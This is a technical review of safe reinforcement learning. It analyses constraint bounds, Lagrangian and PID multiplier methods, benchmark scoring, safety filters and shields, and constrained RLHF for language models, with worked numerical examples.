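Here ε_C is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the average cost advantage of the new policy's actions. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the policy can violate the constraint by up to 1,400 × ε_C. If each step costs at most 1, the total discounted cost can't exceed 100, so the bound is useless unless ε_C is below about 0.07. To guarantee a violation of at most 1, the average cost advantage would have to be within 0.0007 of zero in every state, including states that the policy almost never visits.

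Achiam and colleagues also describe an update that never breaks the limit, provided the initial policy meets it. The update adds the worst-case prediction error to the predicted cost, so the more the policy changes, the further below the limit its predicted cost must be. They don't use it, because the steps would be too small when γ is close to 1. For example, suppose the old policy's cost is 1 unit below the limit, ε_C is 0.1 and the step doesn't reduce the predicted cost. The KL divergence could then be at most about 0.0000005, which is about 20,000 times smaller than a δ of 0.01.

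### From the bound to the running algorithm

Even the looser update takes too much computation to solve exactly for a network with thousands of weights, so the program treats predicted reward and cost as linear functions of the weights and the KL divergence as a quadratic one. It estimates all of them from a sample of episodes. Solving this simpler problem requires multiplying by the inverse of a very large matrix, and the program approximates the result with an iterative method (conjugate gradients).

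Because of these approximations, the proposed step may break the constraint. CPO then shortens the step until the constraint holds, but it can check this only against sampled estimates. If the policy is so far over the limit that no permitted step would fix it, CPO uses that update only to reduce cost, without regard to reward.

As a safety margin, Achiam and colleagues also train a model to predict the probability that the agent will soon enter an unsafe state, and add that probability to the cost. In their experiments, a point robot, a four-legged ant and a humanoid had to run in circles without leaving a safe zone. The point robot and the ant also had to collect apples while avoiding bombs. Training was repeated five or ten times with different random seeds, and CPO kept the cost close to the limit in every task. Most of the plotted costs include the margin, since that is what the algorithm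 limits. A separate comparison of true costs shows that the margin made up for nearly all of the approximation error.

The proof therefore covers a different algorithm from the one that runs.

### The 2019 results

Ray and colleagues compared CPO with Lagrangian versions of PPO and TRPO, using three seeds per task. They trained each point and car robot for 10 million steps and each Doggo for 100 million. To combine results across tasks, they divided each method's return, and the amount by which its average cost exceeded 25, by the corresponding values for ordinary PPO, which ignores cost.

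| Method | Return, all 18 tasks | Excess cost, all 18 tasks | Return, Doggo only | Excess cost, Doggo only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 0.69 | 1.51 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 1.07 |

On a task where PPO has an average cost of 125, an excess of 0.59 means a cost of 84, and an excess of 0.03 means a cost of 28. The Lagrangian methods therefore came close to the limit, but CPO did not. With the Doggo robot, CPO exceeded the limit by more than an algorithm that ignored cost.

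Ray and colleagues attribute this result to approximation errors in CPO and infer that these tasks are harder than the earlier ones. But they also left out the learned predictor that had supplied the safety margin in 2017. They tuned every method by hand and warn that the results may not reflect any method's best performance.

The Lagrangian policies met the limit but may have been far from optimal. PPO-Lagrangian got essentially no reward with the Doggo robot, and a robot that hardly moves can easily avoid hazards.

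Whether Lagrangian methods succeed also depends on the task and the tuning. In Low and colleagues' tests, PPO-Lagrangian met the limit on only 7 of 12 tasks.

### Why multipliers overshoot

The multiplier λ in a Lagrangian method depends on the sum of past violations, so it responds late. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) point out in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* that this is what control engineers call integral control, which is known to overshoot and oscillate.

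A simple model shows why. Let e be the amount by which the cost exceeds the limit, and suppose that e falls at a rate of λ − λ*, so the cost is steady when the multiplier is exactly right. The usual update makes λ rise at a rate of K × e. Putting the two together gives

e″ = −K × e,

which is the equation of a weight on a spring without friction. The cost swings above and below the limit for ever. Each time it comes back down to the limit, λ is at its highest, so the cost keeps falling. With K = 0.01, one full swing takes about 63 rounds of training.

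In real training, curvature in the reward and cost functions can damp the swings, so they may die out. But new swings can start when the agent learns something new. In one of Achiam and colleagues' experiments, an ant trained with a Lagrangian method roughly met its cost limit until about iteration 350, when it learned to run. Its cost then shot up because the multiplier was far too low for a running ant. Starting with a very high multiplier kept the point robot safe but could substantially reduce its reward.

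Stooke and colleagues add two terms to the multiplier. The proportional term is K_P × e, so λ responds at once to the current violation. In the model this adds friction:

e″ = −K × e − K_P × e′.

With K = 0.01, a K_P of 0.2 is enough to stop the oscillation. The derivative term raises λ while the cost is rising, even if the cost is still below the limit, and does nothing while the cost falls. Together, the three terms form a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, which is standard in industrial control.

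The researchers tested this on four Safety Gym tasks with a version of PPO, averaging four runs per setting. They scored each training run by the total amount by which its policies exceeded the limit. The proportional term reduced this total over a wide range of K. Without it, a larger K also reduced the swings, but the multiplier then jumped between extremes and the robot earned less reward.

On one of the harder Doggo tasks, with a limit of 50, the new method reached combinations of high reward and low total violation that the ordinary Lagrangian method did not reach at any value of K. Better policies therefore existed that the older method had failed to find. This doesn't show how much reward was possible in the 2019 tests, where the limit was 25.

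Convergence proofs for Lagrangian methods have relied on the multiplier changing more slowly than the policy, so that the policy is nearly optimal for each value of the multiplier. But a slow multiplier leaves violations uncorrected for longer. The PID version corrects them sooner, but Stooke and colleagues leave a rigorous analysis of its dynamics to later work.

### Newer remedies

PID control has three settings to tune, and good values for one task may not suit another. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses active disturbance rejection control, which treats everything that moves the cost unexpectedly, including noise and changes in the policy, as a single disturbance. It estimates this disturbance from recent costs and sets the multiplier to cancel it. The method also replaces the fixed limit with a target that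 starts at the policy's current cost and falls smoothly to the limit. PID control is a special case of the method.

The table shows how often the cost exceeded the limit during training on two tasks. In CarPush a car pushes a box, and in RacecarGoal a racing car drives to goals.

| Algorithm and task | Ordinary multiplier | PID | Zhang and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, CarPush | 68% | 62% | 42% |
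| PPO, RacecarGoal | 81% | 72% | 47% |
| TRPO, CarPush | 55% | 45% | 29% |
| TRPO, RacecarGoal | 64% | 49% | 34% |
| TD3, CarPush | 81% | 70% | 41% |
| TD3, RacecarGoal | 75% | 73% | 71% |

The new method did best in every row, although with TD3 on RacecarGoal the difference is well within the variation between runs. Violations remained common, and some were by design, since the moving target is looser early in training. The method also still needs tuning. With PPO on RacecarGoal, changing one setting from 0.01 to 1 raised the violation rate from 20% to 70%, though that was still below PID's 79%.

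Zhang and colleagues prove that their multiplier is stable and responds with less delay than the ordinary one, but only for a simplified model in which the disturbance changes at a limited rate. They estimate that rate from the costs they observe in training, so a sudden change, such as when the ant learns to run, could break the assumption.

*SafeMPO* (Mattick et al., 2026) splits each update into two steps. The algorithm first solves a problem that doesn't involve a neural network, and the solution is guaranteed to move towards the set of feasible policies. It then trains the network to copy that solution. The paper proves that updates of this general kind converge to the safe set, and reports that even the simplest version of the algorithm does as well as highly tuned methods or better. However, the deployed policy is the network's copy, so its safety also depends on how accurate the copy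 is, as with the neural version of the collision-avoidance table.

### PointGoal1-Hard

In Safety Gym's PointGoal1 task, a point robot can drive through a hazard zone without ending the episode. Nangue Tasse and colleagues made a harder version in which touching a hazard ends the episode. They used it to compare a variant of TRPO that learns its own penalty for failure with ordinary TRPO, TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO, over ten seeds.

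In the learning curves that Nangue Tasse and colleagues present, the three standard methods ended up with similar returns and a relatively high failure rate. Their episodes were short, which suggests that the robot drove fast towards the goal and often hit something. With the learned penalty, the robot failed far less often and still reached its goals, though with a lower return.

In this comparison, the first contact ends the episode, so an episode's total cost is at most 1. No policy can therefore exceed the limit of 25 that the researchers tried in additional tests. Under that limit, TRPO-Lagrangian's multiplier stays at zero, which makes the algorithm identical to TRPO.

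The main comparison sets the limit to 0, the best value found. No policy can be safer than that, so the duality theorem's condition that some policy does strictly better than the limit fails, and the multiplier can only rise. TRPO-Lagrangian's remaining failures therefore violated its constraint. Either training ended before the multiplier rose high enough, or the algorithm could not find a safer policy at the multipliers it reached.

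*Safe Value Functions*, by Massiani and colleagues, claims that plain penalties did well on Safety Gym. The 2019 benchmark supports this only indirectly, because the penalties tested on it were adjustable. Achiam and colleagues tested fixed penalties in 2017 and found that the results were sensitive to the penalty's size. In the ant's circle task, a penalty of 1 per unit of cost led to very high costs, while with a penalty of 5 the ant never earned any reward.

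PointGoal1-Hard provides better evidence that penalties work, although the algorithm adjusts the penalty here too. The task also resembles the setting of the penalty theorems, since failure ends the episode and the designer wants no failures. On the original PointGoal1, where the robot can continue after touching a hazard, the same method had lower costs during training than the other three methods but struggled to earn reward. The theory would suggest roughly this result for a task that allows some risk.

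### How scoring changes the result

Zhang and colleagues report both the average cost and the violation rate of trained policies on Swimmer, one of the velocity tasks.

| Method | Average cost | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| PPO with PID | 22.4 | 28% |
| PPO with the new method | 16.8 | 14% |
| TRPO with PID | 21.3 | 38% |
| TRPO with the new method | 19.0 | 12% |

All four averages are below the customary limit of 25, and a benchmark that reported only averages would show little difference in safety. But the worst of the four has about three times the violation rate of the best.

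Results also depend on which policy is tested. Suppose training alternates between policies with episode costs of 0 and 50, spending equal time on each. The cost rate is 0.025, so the average training episode meets the limit, but the final policy's cost may be either 0 or 50, depending on when training stops. Ray and colleagues acknowledge this weakness of the cost rate. Stooke and colleagues' score avoids it by counting only costs above the limit, so safe periods can't offset unsafe ones.

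Choosing the best saved policy instead of the last one creates a different bias. Suppose a policy's true average cost is 30, the limit is 25, and the standard deviation across episodes is 50. If the researcher tests the policy on 20 episodes, the measured average will be below the limit about a third of the time. If the researcher tests ten such policies, there is a 98% chance that at least one will pass and can be chosen, even though its true cost is above the limit. Testing the chosen policy on new episodes would remove the bias.

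Averaging over seeds can hide failures in the same way. Three training runs with costs of 5, 10 and 55 average 23.3, which meets the limit of 25, although the third policy's cost is more than twice the limit. Ray and colleagues avoid this by calculating each run's excess over the limit before averaging, which gives 10 here instead of zero.

With few seeds, chance can also determine which method looks best. In Zhang and colleagues' main comparison, TRPO-Lagrangian has a violation rate of 64% on RacecarGoal, with a standard deviation of 23 points between runs. In their test of different settings, the same method has a rate of 87% on the same task.

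*Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) notes that many benchmark studies compare only the return and cost of the final policy, which leaves out safety during training.

### Failed optimisation or a lenient constraint?

A robot that touches hazards in 25 of its 1,000 steps may be within the limit its designer set. If risky shortcuts earn more reward, the optimal policy uses its whole allowance. Stooke and colleagues set a much higher limit in several of their experiments, allowing Doggo to behave unsafely in 200 of its 1,000 steps. Contact with hazards within these limits is not evidence against the theorems or the algorithms.

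An average cost above the limit, however, is a failure of optimisation if some policy can meet the limit. The 2019 results show that meeting it was at least very nearly possible, because the Lagrangian methods exceeded it by only a few per cent of PPO's excess on the same tasks. CPO's much larger excess was therefore a failure of optimisation.

Hazra and colleagues' method, IP3O, provides a more precise example. It adds a penalty to PPO's objective that grows in proportion to the excess cost, with a weight η. Below the limit, the penalty turns into a small bonus for extra safety, which levels off as the cost falls. If x is the cost minus the limit, the penalty below the limit is

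ηα × (exp(x/α) − 1),

where α controls how far the bonus extends. Hazra and colleagues' theorem states that when η is at least λ*, this problem has the same solutions as the constrained one. In fact, its optimum can be slightly safer. If a unit of cost is worth λ* in reward, the best trade-off is where η × exp(x/α) = λ*, which puts the cost α × ln(η/λ*) below the limit. With η at twice λ*, that is a margin of 0.35 for α = 0.5 and 0.07 for α = 0.1.

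An exactly optimal policy would therefore stay within the limit at either setting. But Hazra and colleagues report frequent violations on the Safety Gymnasium navigation tasks, where they used α = 0.1. If their η was above λ*, the violations came from imperfect training, and a margin of 0.07 on a limit of 25 is far too small to absorb the errors. On Half-Cheetah and Humanoid, raising α from 0.1 to 0.5 improved compliance but reduced reward.

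A designer who can't accept any violations might set the limit to zero, but then the algorithm has very little to learn from. Ray and colleagues observe that methods without a replay buffer have to keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them. Their point and car robots trained on batches of 30 episodes, for about 10,000 episodes in all. A policy that touches a hazard in one episode out of 1,000 would do so in about one batch out of 33. In the other batches it touches no hazards, so nothing distinguishes it from a perfectly safe policy.

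## Which guarantees hold without an optimal policy?

A safety filter can guarantee safety for any policy, even an untrained one, as long as the filter stays in place and its model of the environment is right. The filter checks each action before the agent carries it out and replaces any that could lead to failure. Whether the policy is close to optimal affects only how well the agent does its task. Designers can also build the safety constraint into the network or test the finished policy, neither of which requires an optimal policy. All three methods depend on other conditions, usually an accurate model of the environment.

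### How a safety filter works

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, define a perfect filter. It uses the largest set of states from which some policy can avoid failure with certainty. In a deterministic environment, this set is the viability kernel. At each step:

1. The policy proposes an action.
2. The filter works out every state that the action could lead to.
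3. If all of those states are in the safe set, the agent carries out the action unchanged.
4. Otherwise, the agent carries out a substitute action that cannot lead out of the safe set.

A substitute always exists because the set excludes states without one. An agent that starts in the set therefore never leaves it. This argument doesn't depend on the reward, the training algorithm or the quality of the policy.

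The filter replaces every lunge with sorting, so the robot that sorts parcels at the top of a ramp never breaks, even if it acts at random. Without a filter, the designer needs a penalty above 41.2 and training that removes lunging completely.

The guarantee ends when the operator removes the filter. In the filtered environment, proposing a lunge has the same effect as proposing to sort, so a policy that proposes a lunge at every step is optimal. Without the filter, that policy lunges at once and breaks the robot.

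### Does a filter cost performance?

A perfect filter doesn't lower the best achievable performance. Oh and colleagues prove that a policy within ε of the best value in the filtered environment is also within ε of the best safe policy's value in the original environment, provided it runs through the same filter.

The proof works because the agent can carry out the same actions in both problems. The filter leaves safe actions unchanged and replaces unsafe ones with safe ones, so the agent in the filtered environment can carry out exactly the safe actions. Choosing the best proposal there is therefore equivalent to choosing the best safe action in the original environment, and the two problems have the same optimal values.

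Unlike the safety guarantee, this result depends on training. Under the theorem, an algorithm that converges on ordinary decision problems also converges on filtered ones. But soft actor-critic, which Oh and colleagues use in their experiments, has no convergence guarantee when its critic is a neural network. If training stalls, the agent stays safe but may do its task badly.

The performance result also requires a filter that never blocks a safe action. If a cautious filter blocks a safe shortcut that would add 5 units of reward, more training can't recover that reward. Perfect filters are hard to compute because exact methods are impractical above about six continuous state dimensions, and the tasks in the paper's experiments have 40 and 72.

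### A filtered car in Safety Gymnasium

The experiments use a simulated car and two tasks with fixed layouts. In Goal, the car has to reach a target without hitting four pillars or a surrounding wall. In Circle, it has to drive fast around a circle without crossing a wall. Oh and colleagues first trained a fallback policy to keep the car out of danger and a network to estimate how safe each state is, then built two approximate filters.

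The value filter compares the network's safety estimate with a threshold. The rollout filter simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy and allows the action only if the car can come to a safe stop. If the check fails, the car follows the fallback policy, which the last successful check showed to end in a stop.

Over five training runs per task, the rollout filter had no violations on either task. The value filter had some, because of errors in its network, but fewer than CPO or soft actor-critic without a filter. Both filtered versions ended with at least as much reward as the unfiltered methods. On Circle, the rollout version learned faster and earned more reward than any other, probably because the filter kept the agent from driving unproductively into the wall.

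The count of zero crashes depends on a simulator that predicts the car's motion correctly, and on knowing that a stopped car is safe. It covers only the training of the task policy, which took 100,000 steps on Goal and 150,000 on Circle. It leaves out any crashes during the other 2 million steps needed to train the fallback policy. An engineer who had to train the fallback policy on a physical car could not expect to avoid crashes.

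### Shields for random environments

If every action carries some risk, no filter can guarantee safety. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) instead presents a shield that restricts the agent's choices before it acts, so that the probability of ever failing stays within a limit p.

The algorithm first computes, for each state, an upper bound β on the lowest risk of failure any policy can achieve from there. It then adds a risk budget, initially p, to the state. When the agent acts, it chooses probabilities for its actions and a new budget for each state it might reach. The average of the new budgets must not exceed the current budget, and no state's budget may be below its β.

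A failed state has a β of 1, so it uses up a full unit of budget. The probability of having failed by any step therefore can't exceed the average budget at that step, which is never more than p. This holds for every policy that chooses from the shield's options using only the current state and budget, however badly it performs the task. The limit applies to total undiscounted risk, so late failures count in full.

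The warehouse robot, which has a 1% limit on falls, would fall in 2% of runs if it always took the ledge and in none if it always took the corridor. The shield allows any mixture that takes the ledge at most half the time, so even an untrained policy falls in at most 1% of runs. The best policy is still to choose between the two routes with a fair coin toss.

The shield needs a finite model with known probabilities for everything that affects safety. If the ledge's risk is 2% in the model but 4% in reality, the shield allows falls in 2% of runs, twice the 1% limit.

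Hamel-De le Court and colleagues trained PPO inside the shield on several small problems, with risk limits between 0.1% and 5%. The largest was a version of Pacman with more than 100,000 states, even with the coins left out of its safety model. The shielded agent met its limit throughout training and testing. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian appeared to learn the constraints but did not earn good rewards. On two bridge-crossing tasks, the shielded agent learned much more slowly than ordinary PPO, which took the direct but dangerous route.

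### How replacing actions affects learning

Filters for continuous actions often use projection, which replaces an unsafe action with the closest safe one. Suppose a robot's speed near people is limited to 1 metre per second. Proposals of 1.5 and 3 metres per second both become 1, so they earn the same reward. If the best speed is 0.8, a policy that proposes 3 gets no signal to slow down, because proposing 2.9 earns the same reward.

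Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing and study it in two designs. If the filter is part of the environment, the critic learns the value of each proposal. An accurate critic gives the same value to all proposals that the filter maps to the same action, so the gradient towards the safe actions disappears. An inaccurate critic may keep some gradient by chance. If the filter is part of the policy, training differentiates through the projection, whose derivative in the blocked direction is exactly zero whatever the critic estimates.

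The two designs have the same optimal value. They also produce identical updates for algorithms that sample their actions and use a critic that takes only the state as input. But with TD3, which uses a deterministic policy, placing the filter inside the policy gave worse results on three of four tasks, and several runs failed to converge.

Penalizing the distance between the proposed and executed actions restores the missing gradient. With this or a similar remedy, the version with the filter inside the policy matched or beat the other version on every task, but needed 3 to 12 times as much computation. A badly chosen penalty weight can reduce the reward but not the safety, because the filter still checks every action.

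Projection can also be slow after deployment if it has to solve an optimisation problem at every step. In *Closed-form Action Projection for Constrained World Model Planning in Robotics*, Bagci, Bi and colleagues (2026) avoid this for limits on contact force and velocity. They use a formula to calculate the permitted actions from the current state of the robot's low-level controller.

### A hard override against a Lagrangian penalty

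*Learning When to Act* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026) compared a filter with a Lagrangian method. The policies had to balance a pendulum, a pole on a cart, and a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. At each decision, the policy chose a control input and how long to hold it. Holding an input longer earned more reward because it saves communication, but it also gives the system more time to tip over.

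Before each action, a linear model predicts the tilt at the end of the interval. If the predicted tilt is too large, the override switches control to a classical controller for the shortest allowed interval. The Lagrangian version uses the same prediction but only subtracts an adjustable penalty from the reward. Both versions used deep Q-learning, with three training runs per system and 100 test episodes per run.

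The table shows the share of time steps in which the real tilt exceeded the limit, with the standard deviation across training runs. "Best" is the saved policy with the highest average reward per step during training.

| System | Lagrangian, best | Lagrangian, final | Override, best and final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 8.0% ± 3.8 | 43.5% ± 48.6 | 0% |
| Cart-pole | 0.0% ± 0.0 | 0.3% ± 0.2 | 0% |
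| Quadrotor | 35.4% ± 5.9 | 59.4% ± 12.5 | 0% |

The spread for the pendulum's final policies is larger than the mean. With only three runs, these figures imply that one policy exceeded the limit in at least 95% of its steps and the other two in at most about 35%. On cart-pole, the Lagrangian method's violation rate is almost as low as the override's, but its best policies used intervals only half as long. Many episodes with its final policies ended early, which the violation rate doesn't show.

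The learned policies still depended on the override. On the quadrotor, it replaced 12.2% of the final policies' actions, with a standard deviation of 14.3 points. The override also tolerated some model error in tests. When the cart-pole system had 30% less mass than the model assumed, the override replaced 13.9% of actions and the system stayed stable.

Haroon and colleagues prove that the backup controller never increases a measure of distance from balance in a linearised version of each system. As they acknowledge, this doesn't guarantee that the tilt stays within its limit, and it doesn't cover the real, nonlinear motion. The proof therefore doesn't establish that the zeros are true by construction, as they describe them.

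Haroon and colleagues also tested a three-dimensional quadrotor with 12 state variables, for which even the linear proof fails. They switched to soft actor-critic, and neither the override version nor the Lagrangian version had any violations. The two versions also had nearly equal intervals. The test had only one training run per method, but it suggests that some of the Lagrangian violations in the table came from deep Q-learning rather than from the penalty.

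### What if the filter has to come off?

Some filters need heavy computation or equipment that is available only during training. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) presents SAILR, a method for training a policy that can run without a filter.

SAILR needs a backup policy that is safe from the starting state, even if it is useless at the task. When the agent proposes an action, the algorithm estimates the risk of taking it and then following the backup policy. It compares this with the risk of following the backup policy straight away. If the proposal adds too much risk, the backup policy takes over. For the learning algorithm, the episode ends there with a reward of −1, while ordinary rewards lie between 0 and 1. SAILR therefore penalizes the agent for proposing a blocked action, which a perfect filter does not do.

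If the risk estimates are accurate and the final policy is within ε of the best value in this modified problem, then without the filter

discounted risk of the final policy ≤ discounted risk of the backup policy + ε.

The same bound, ε/(p − p*), applies here with a margin of 1, because a blocked action scores at least 1 less than continuing safely. Safety after removal therefore depends on the policy being near-optimal, and discounting again gives late failures little weight.

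The bound guarantees little unless the policy is very close to optimal. With γ = 0.99, the value can be as high as 100, so a policy that falls short by 1% of that maximum has ε = 1, and the bound then allows a failure probability of 1. To guarantee at most one percentage point of extra risk, training has to come within 0.01 of the best value. Reward may also be lower, by up to 2/(1 − γ) times the probability that the filter would interrupt the policy used for comparison. If the filter would interrupt the best safe policy in 1% of runs, the loss could be as much as 2 units.

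SAILR did much better in simulated robot tasks than this worst case suggests. When trained with PPO, it had far fewer unsafe training runs than standard methods, and its final policies performed well and could run safely without the filter.

### Building the constraint into the network

*POLICEd RL* (Bouvier, Nagpal and Mehr, 2024) removes the need for a filter by controlling the shape of the policy near danger. Suppose a robot must not pass a wall. The method defines a buffer zone in front of the wall and requires the robot never to move closer to the wall while inside it. Since the robot would have to cross the zone to reach the wall, it can't get there.

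For a neural network, checking this at every point in the zone would normally be impossible. The method therefore adjusts the network's biases so that its output inside the zone is an affine function of the state (a linear function plus a constant). This works for networks with piecewise linear activation functions such as ReLU.

Suppose also that an affine approximation of the robot's dynamics predicts its speed away from the wall to within ε everywhere in the zone. Here ε is a modelling error, not a shortfall in value. The designer checks that the robot moves away from the wall at a speed of at least 2ε at every corner of the zone, so the predicted speed there is at least ε. An affine function reaches its minimum at a corner, so the predicted speed is at least ε throughout the zone. The real speed differs from the prediction by at most ε, so the robot never moves closer to the wall.

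If ε is 0.1 metres per second, for example, the robot has to retreat at 0.2 metres per second or faster at every corner. A policy that passes this check is safe even if it does its task poorly. Training is not guaranteed to produce such a policy, but the designer can test the condition before deployment.

The method needs a reliable value for ε, but not the equations of motion. The designer can estimate ε from samples, but if the estimate is too low, the proof no longer applies. The number of corners can also double with each state variable, so a box-shaped zone with 20 variables has about a million.

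The theorem covers deterministic dynamics and a single affine constraint, and it requires the action to directly affect the constrained quantity's rate of change. A limit on a robot's position qualifies if the policy sets the robot's velocity, but not if the policy sets its acceleration, because the robot then can't stop at once. A later paper from the same group, *Learning to Provably Satisfy High Relative Degree Constraints for Black-Box Systems* (Bouvier, Nagpal and Mehr, 2024), extends the method to cases like the second. It still assumes deterministic dynamics. Its tests include a simulated space shuttle landing.

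### Checking the finished policy

A designer can also train a policy by any method and then verify it. Verification examines the policy itself, so any resulting guarantee holds even if the policy is far from optimal. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) surveys techniques for doing this with robots.

An exhaustive check covers every state in a model, usually by dividing the states into small cells, as Katz and colleagues did for the collision-avoidance networks. The number of cells typically grows exponentially with the number of state variables, which limits this approach to small systems.

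Simulation scales better but leaves statistical uncertainty. If 3,000 independent runs include no failures, the designer can be 95% confident that the failure probability is below 0.1%. Showing with the same confidence that it is below one in a million would take about 3 million runs without a failure. The result applies only to the starting conditions and environment that the designer tested.

Some algorithms also give a statistical guarantee during training. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends RSGF-RL, an algorithm that satisfies its constraints with high probability throughout learning. The convergence proof shows only that the algorithm reaches a critical point, where no small change gives a first-order improvement, so the safety guarantee doesn't depend on finding the optimum. The paper applies the method to humanoid and aerial robots, whose policies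 are trained in simulation and then used on the real robots without further training, so the guarantee holds on the real robots only as far as the simulation matches them.

### Is the gap closed or moved into the model?

A filter makes safety depend on how closely the model matches the real environment, rather than on whether the learned policy is optimal. Small errors in the model can add up over a long run, just as small errors in a policy do.

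Training can also make a flawed filter more dangerous. Suppose the filter for the ramp robot is built on the false assumption that the robot can brake on the ramp, so it allows the lunge. With no penalty for breaking, lunging then earns more reward than sorting. A well-trained policy will exploit this error, while a poorly trained one may not. It is therefore sensible to keep a penalty for failure alongside the filter, as Haroon and colleagues do.

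Even so, relying on an accurate model instead of an optimal policy is often worthwhile. The model has to describe only what affects safety. In Pacman, for example, the shield needs a model of the ghosts but not the coins. Engineers can test the model separately from any policy, and one filter can serve many tasks in the same environment. A filter is easiest to justify where a simple safe state exists, such as a stopped car. Designers can't build a filter with this guarantee unless someone can specify what counts as failure and predict which actions lead to it.

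## Does the same gap appear when language models are trained under constraints?

A similar gap appears. The ideal problem is easier than general constrained reinforcement learning, because each multiplier has exactly one optimal policy, given by an explicit formula. But a neural network can only approximate that policy, and the proofs for networks guarantee only that training ends near it. Apart from optimisation error, the learned model that scores harm can also make mistakes, which can make an unsafe policy appear to meet the limit.

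### Helpfulness under a limit on harm

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give responses that people prefer. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a separate network, the reward model, learns to give the preferred response a higher score. The language model is the policy, the prompt x is the state, and the whole response y usually counts as a single action.

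Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, collects separate judgements of helpfulness and harmfulness. The first set trains a reward model r(x, y) and the second a cost model c(x, y). The aim is to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π, π_ref)

while keeping the expected cost E[c(x, y)] at or below a limit d. The reference model π_ref is the language model before this stage of training. The KL divergence measures how far the new policy has moved from it, and β sets the price of moving. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, note that maximising the reward without such a term has made responses worse. Because each response is one step, there is no discounting, and the factors of 1/(1 − γ) in earlier bounds disappear.

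### The reweighting formula

In the ideal problem, the policy can be any distribution over responses. Expected reward and cost are linear in the probabilities, and the KL term makes the objective strictly concave. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (2024) shows that this problem has no duality gap. For a fixed multiplier λ, the optimal policy is

π_λ(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp((r(x, y) − λc(x, y))/β) / Z(x),

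where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. In other words, the optimal policy is the reference model with each response reweighted by its reward minus λ times its cost.

Each multiplier has only one optimal policy, so safe and unsafe policies can't tie as they do in the two-action problem. At λ*, the policy in the formula solves the constrained problem. But as with an entropy bonus, no finite multiplier completely rules out a harmful response.

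The multiplier may also have to be accurate. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, give an example with one prompt and two responses, which have rewards of 1 and 0. The constraint allows the first response at most 30% of the time. The reference model gives it 30% of the time, so the best feasible policy is the reference model, and λ* is 1. The table shows how often the optimal policy gives the first response when the multiplier differs slightly from λ*.

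| Multiplier | β = 0.05 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 76% | 32% |
| 1.0 | 30% | 30% |
| 1.1 | 5% | 28% |

A small β lets the policy earn more reward but makes it more sensitive to the multiplier, much like a low temperature with an entropy bonus.

λ* is a single number, and raising λ never raises the expected cost, so binary search can find it. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) do this in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* with a method called LARA, which uses responses sampled from the reference model. They also bound the error from using a finite sample, but the bound has very large constants. If rewards and costs lie between −1 and 1, β is 1, and the search covers multipliers up to 2, then reducing one term of the bound to 0.1 takes about 670 billion responses per prompt. Far smaller samples worked in their experiments.

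Even with the right multiplier, a program can't generate text directly from the formula, because language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and the exact probability of the next token depends on every possible continuation. Engineers therefore either select among sampled responses or train a network to approximate the reweighted policy.

### What a network can guarantee

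With a network, the objective is no longer concave in the weights, and the network may be unable to represent the ideal policy. Chen, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *ConstrainedSQL*, bound the duality gap that results. They assume that the network can match any policy to within ν, both in its response probabilities and in its KL divergence from the reference model. The gap is then at most

(β + B + BΛ) × ν,

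where B bounds the signals and Λ is a sum of multipliers, as in Paternain and colleagues' bound. With β = 0.1, B = 1, Λ = 10 and ν = 0.01, the gap is at most 0.11.

A small gap in value doesn't guarantee a small constraint violation. *Alignment of large language models with constrained learning* (2025) also bounds the difference in constraint values between the learned policy and the ideal solution. This bound shrinks with the square root of ν, so making it ten times smaller requires a network that is a hundred times more accurate. Elenter and colleagues' theorem for supervised learning has the same square root. That theorem requires curvature, which the KL term provides when training language models.

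The result still relies on training that nearly maximises the Lagrangian for each multiplier. Li and colleagues note that this inner problem is non-convex for a network, that training solves it only approximately, and that solving it for every multiplier can take a lot of computation. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* avoids the repetition by using the formula to find the multiplier in advance, but that multiplier is the one for the ideal policy, which the network may not reach. Li and colleagues instead study a method that takes one step at a time and deploys the final policy.

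Standard primal-dual updates can circle the solution without reaching it. In the two-response example, they never settled when the step sizes for the policy and the multiplier were both 0.6. A linear approximation near the solution suggests that they would settle if the multiplier's step size were below about 0.24.

Li and colleagues propose an optimistic primal-dual method, which corrects each update using a prediction of the next one. For ideal policies, they prove that a bound on the distance to the solution shrinks by a constant factor ρ each round, so the final policy converges to the solution. For networks, the bound has an extra term that approaches 2e/(1 − ρ), where e reflects the error in each update. With ρ = 0.99, that is 200e. The final policy is therefore guaranteed only to reach a neighbourhood of the solution.

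Part of that distance is a KL divergence, which Pinsker's inequality converts into a bound on harm. Suppose the constraint limits the probability that a response is harmful, and the final policy is within 0.02 of the solution in KL divergence. The policy can then exceed the limit by up to 10 percentage points, so a policy trained to a 5% limit could give harmful responses 15% of the time.

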